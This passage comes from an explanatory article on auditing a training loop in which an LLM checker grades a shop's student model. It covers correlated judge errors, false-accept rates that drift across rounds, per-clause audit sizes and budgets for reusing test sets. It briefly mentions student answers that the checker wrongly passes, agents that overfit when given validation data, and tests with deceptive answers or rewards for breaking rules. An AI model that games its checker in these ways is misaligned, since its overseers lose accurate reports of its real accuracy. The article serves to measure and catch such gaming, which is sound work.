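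At that correlation, the shop's 160 answers provide about as much information as 34 independent ones, and its 48 wrong answers about as much as 10, so the bound is roughly 25% instead of 6%. Marking 20 more requests would improve the audit more than sampling eight answers to each of the first 20.

The correlation of 0.53 may not apply to the shop. Xin studied matching programs and computed the correlation from their verdicts, without human labels. It was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Part of the correlation may also reflect difficulty, since some questions produce more errors than others, and the study does not measure how much. That share matters for theories of how errors affect training, but much less for the audit, because the eight results provide little information about other requests, whatever makes them similar.

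The same formula limits the gain from adding judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine judges with 100 human annotations per item and found that they were worth about two independent votes. On one dataset, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong, so the shop can't treat a unanimous panel as a reference. The best single judge also did about as well as the majority vote on this dataset and better on two others.

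### What to measure in each round

After each round, the new student should answer the audit cases, and the checker should judge those answers. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that asks for both of the checker's error rates, with an interval, on the student's own answers at the start and end of training. It also asks for the true score beside the score used in training, and for results by category. A shop that decides after every round whether to continue needs these figures every time:

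- the false-accept and false-reject rates on the current student's answers, with the number of wrong and correct answers behind each;
- the student's accuracy against the staff's decisions, next to the checker's pass rate;
- both results for each clause;
- accuracy on uses of the rules that never appeared in training.

Old error rates can give a misleading estimate of the student's accuracy. In the earlier example of hidden errors, the false-accept rate had risen from 30% to 63% by the third round, when the checker passed 86% of answers. If the shop corrected that pass rate with the first round's error rates, it would conclude that the student was right about 94% of the time, when the true figure was 86%.

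*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. PPI++, using marked answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference. Two rounds of one student are probably more alike than two companies' models, but the shop can't know that without measuring.

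The checker should stay fixed between rounds. Rajput and colleagues kept the same checking model, prompt and settings throughout, so that any change in its results had to come from the student. Reusing the audit cases also makes two rounds easier to compare, since only the cases whose result changed matter. With 20 cases, few results will change. Even if every change is an improvement, it takes six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

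Showing that the false-accept rate is below 5% on each of 12 clauses would take 60 wrong answers per clause, or 2,400 cases in total if 30% of answers are wrong. The shop can instead look for serious misreadings of each clause, which takes far fewer cases. If the student gets half of the requests under a clause wrong, five marked cases have a 97% chance of including at least one mistake. Five cases per clause come to 60 in total, and they should include the four clauses that the shop's references don't cover. To estimate overall accuracy from these cases, the shop must weight each clause by how often customers' requests involve it.

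The cases that test unpractised uses should resemble the harder tests in the battery experiment. If training contained only single requests, the audit cases might require the model to work out the last day a customer can return an item, or to apply two clauses at once. A few should offer an unfamiliar reward for breaking a rule.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend recording the checker's version and settings, testing it with deliberately deceptive answers, auditing the reference labels, and reporting the final round as well as the best one. Repeating the training would show how much the result depends on chance. For the shop, accurate references matter most. If staff have wrongly marked one of the six answers as incorrect, a checker that correctly accepts it will appear to have a false-accept rate of 17%.

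### When the audit set wears out

An audit set loses value each time someone acts on its results. Suppose five rounds produce five students that each answer 80% of cases correctly, and the shop keeps the one that scores best on 20 audit cases. If the students' errors are independent, the winner will score about 90% on average. The students share most of their weaknesses, so the real overestimate would be smaller, but the shop still needs fresh cases to measure the student it chose.

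Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, turn this into a budget. The user decides in advance how many models, $H$, a test set will evaluate, and the system asks for a new set once it has evaluated them. To estimate accuracy within a margin $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ that any of the $H$ results is off by more, the set needs

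$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta_H)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

cases. If the developers don't see the results, $\delta_H = \delta/H$. If they see whether each model passed, $\delta_H = \delta/2^H$, because there are $2^H$ possible histories of passes and failures and the next model may depend on any of them. With a margin of 10 points and $\delta = 0.05$, four rounds need 220 cases if the results stay hidden and 289 if the developers see them. For 32 rounds, the numbers are 324 and 1,259.

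These are worst-case figures, and reuse often does less harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on much-used benchmarks have largely carried over to new test sets. In its experiments, AI agents that searched for better models made real progress, but the researchers could make the same agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data. A shop with 20 cases has little protection against overfitting if the developer reads each failure and adjusts the prompt to fix it. The formula for visible results assumes that developers learn only whether a model passed, not the details of each mistake.

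The simplest arrangement is for a staff member who doesn't work on the loop to keep the audit cases and tell the developer only whether the student passed. The shop needs a new set once it has used the current one for the planned number of rounds, or as soon as anyone changes the prompt, the checker or the training data in response to one of its cases. The old cases can still be used as examples for the judge or as training data. The new ones should come from recent requests, since customers may have started asking about other things. A rulebook change can also make references out of date immediately, and staff must then decide the affected cases again.
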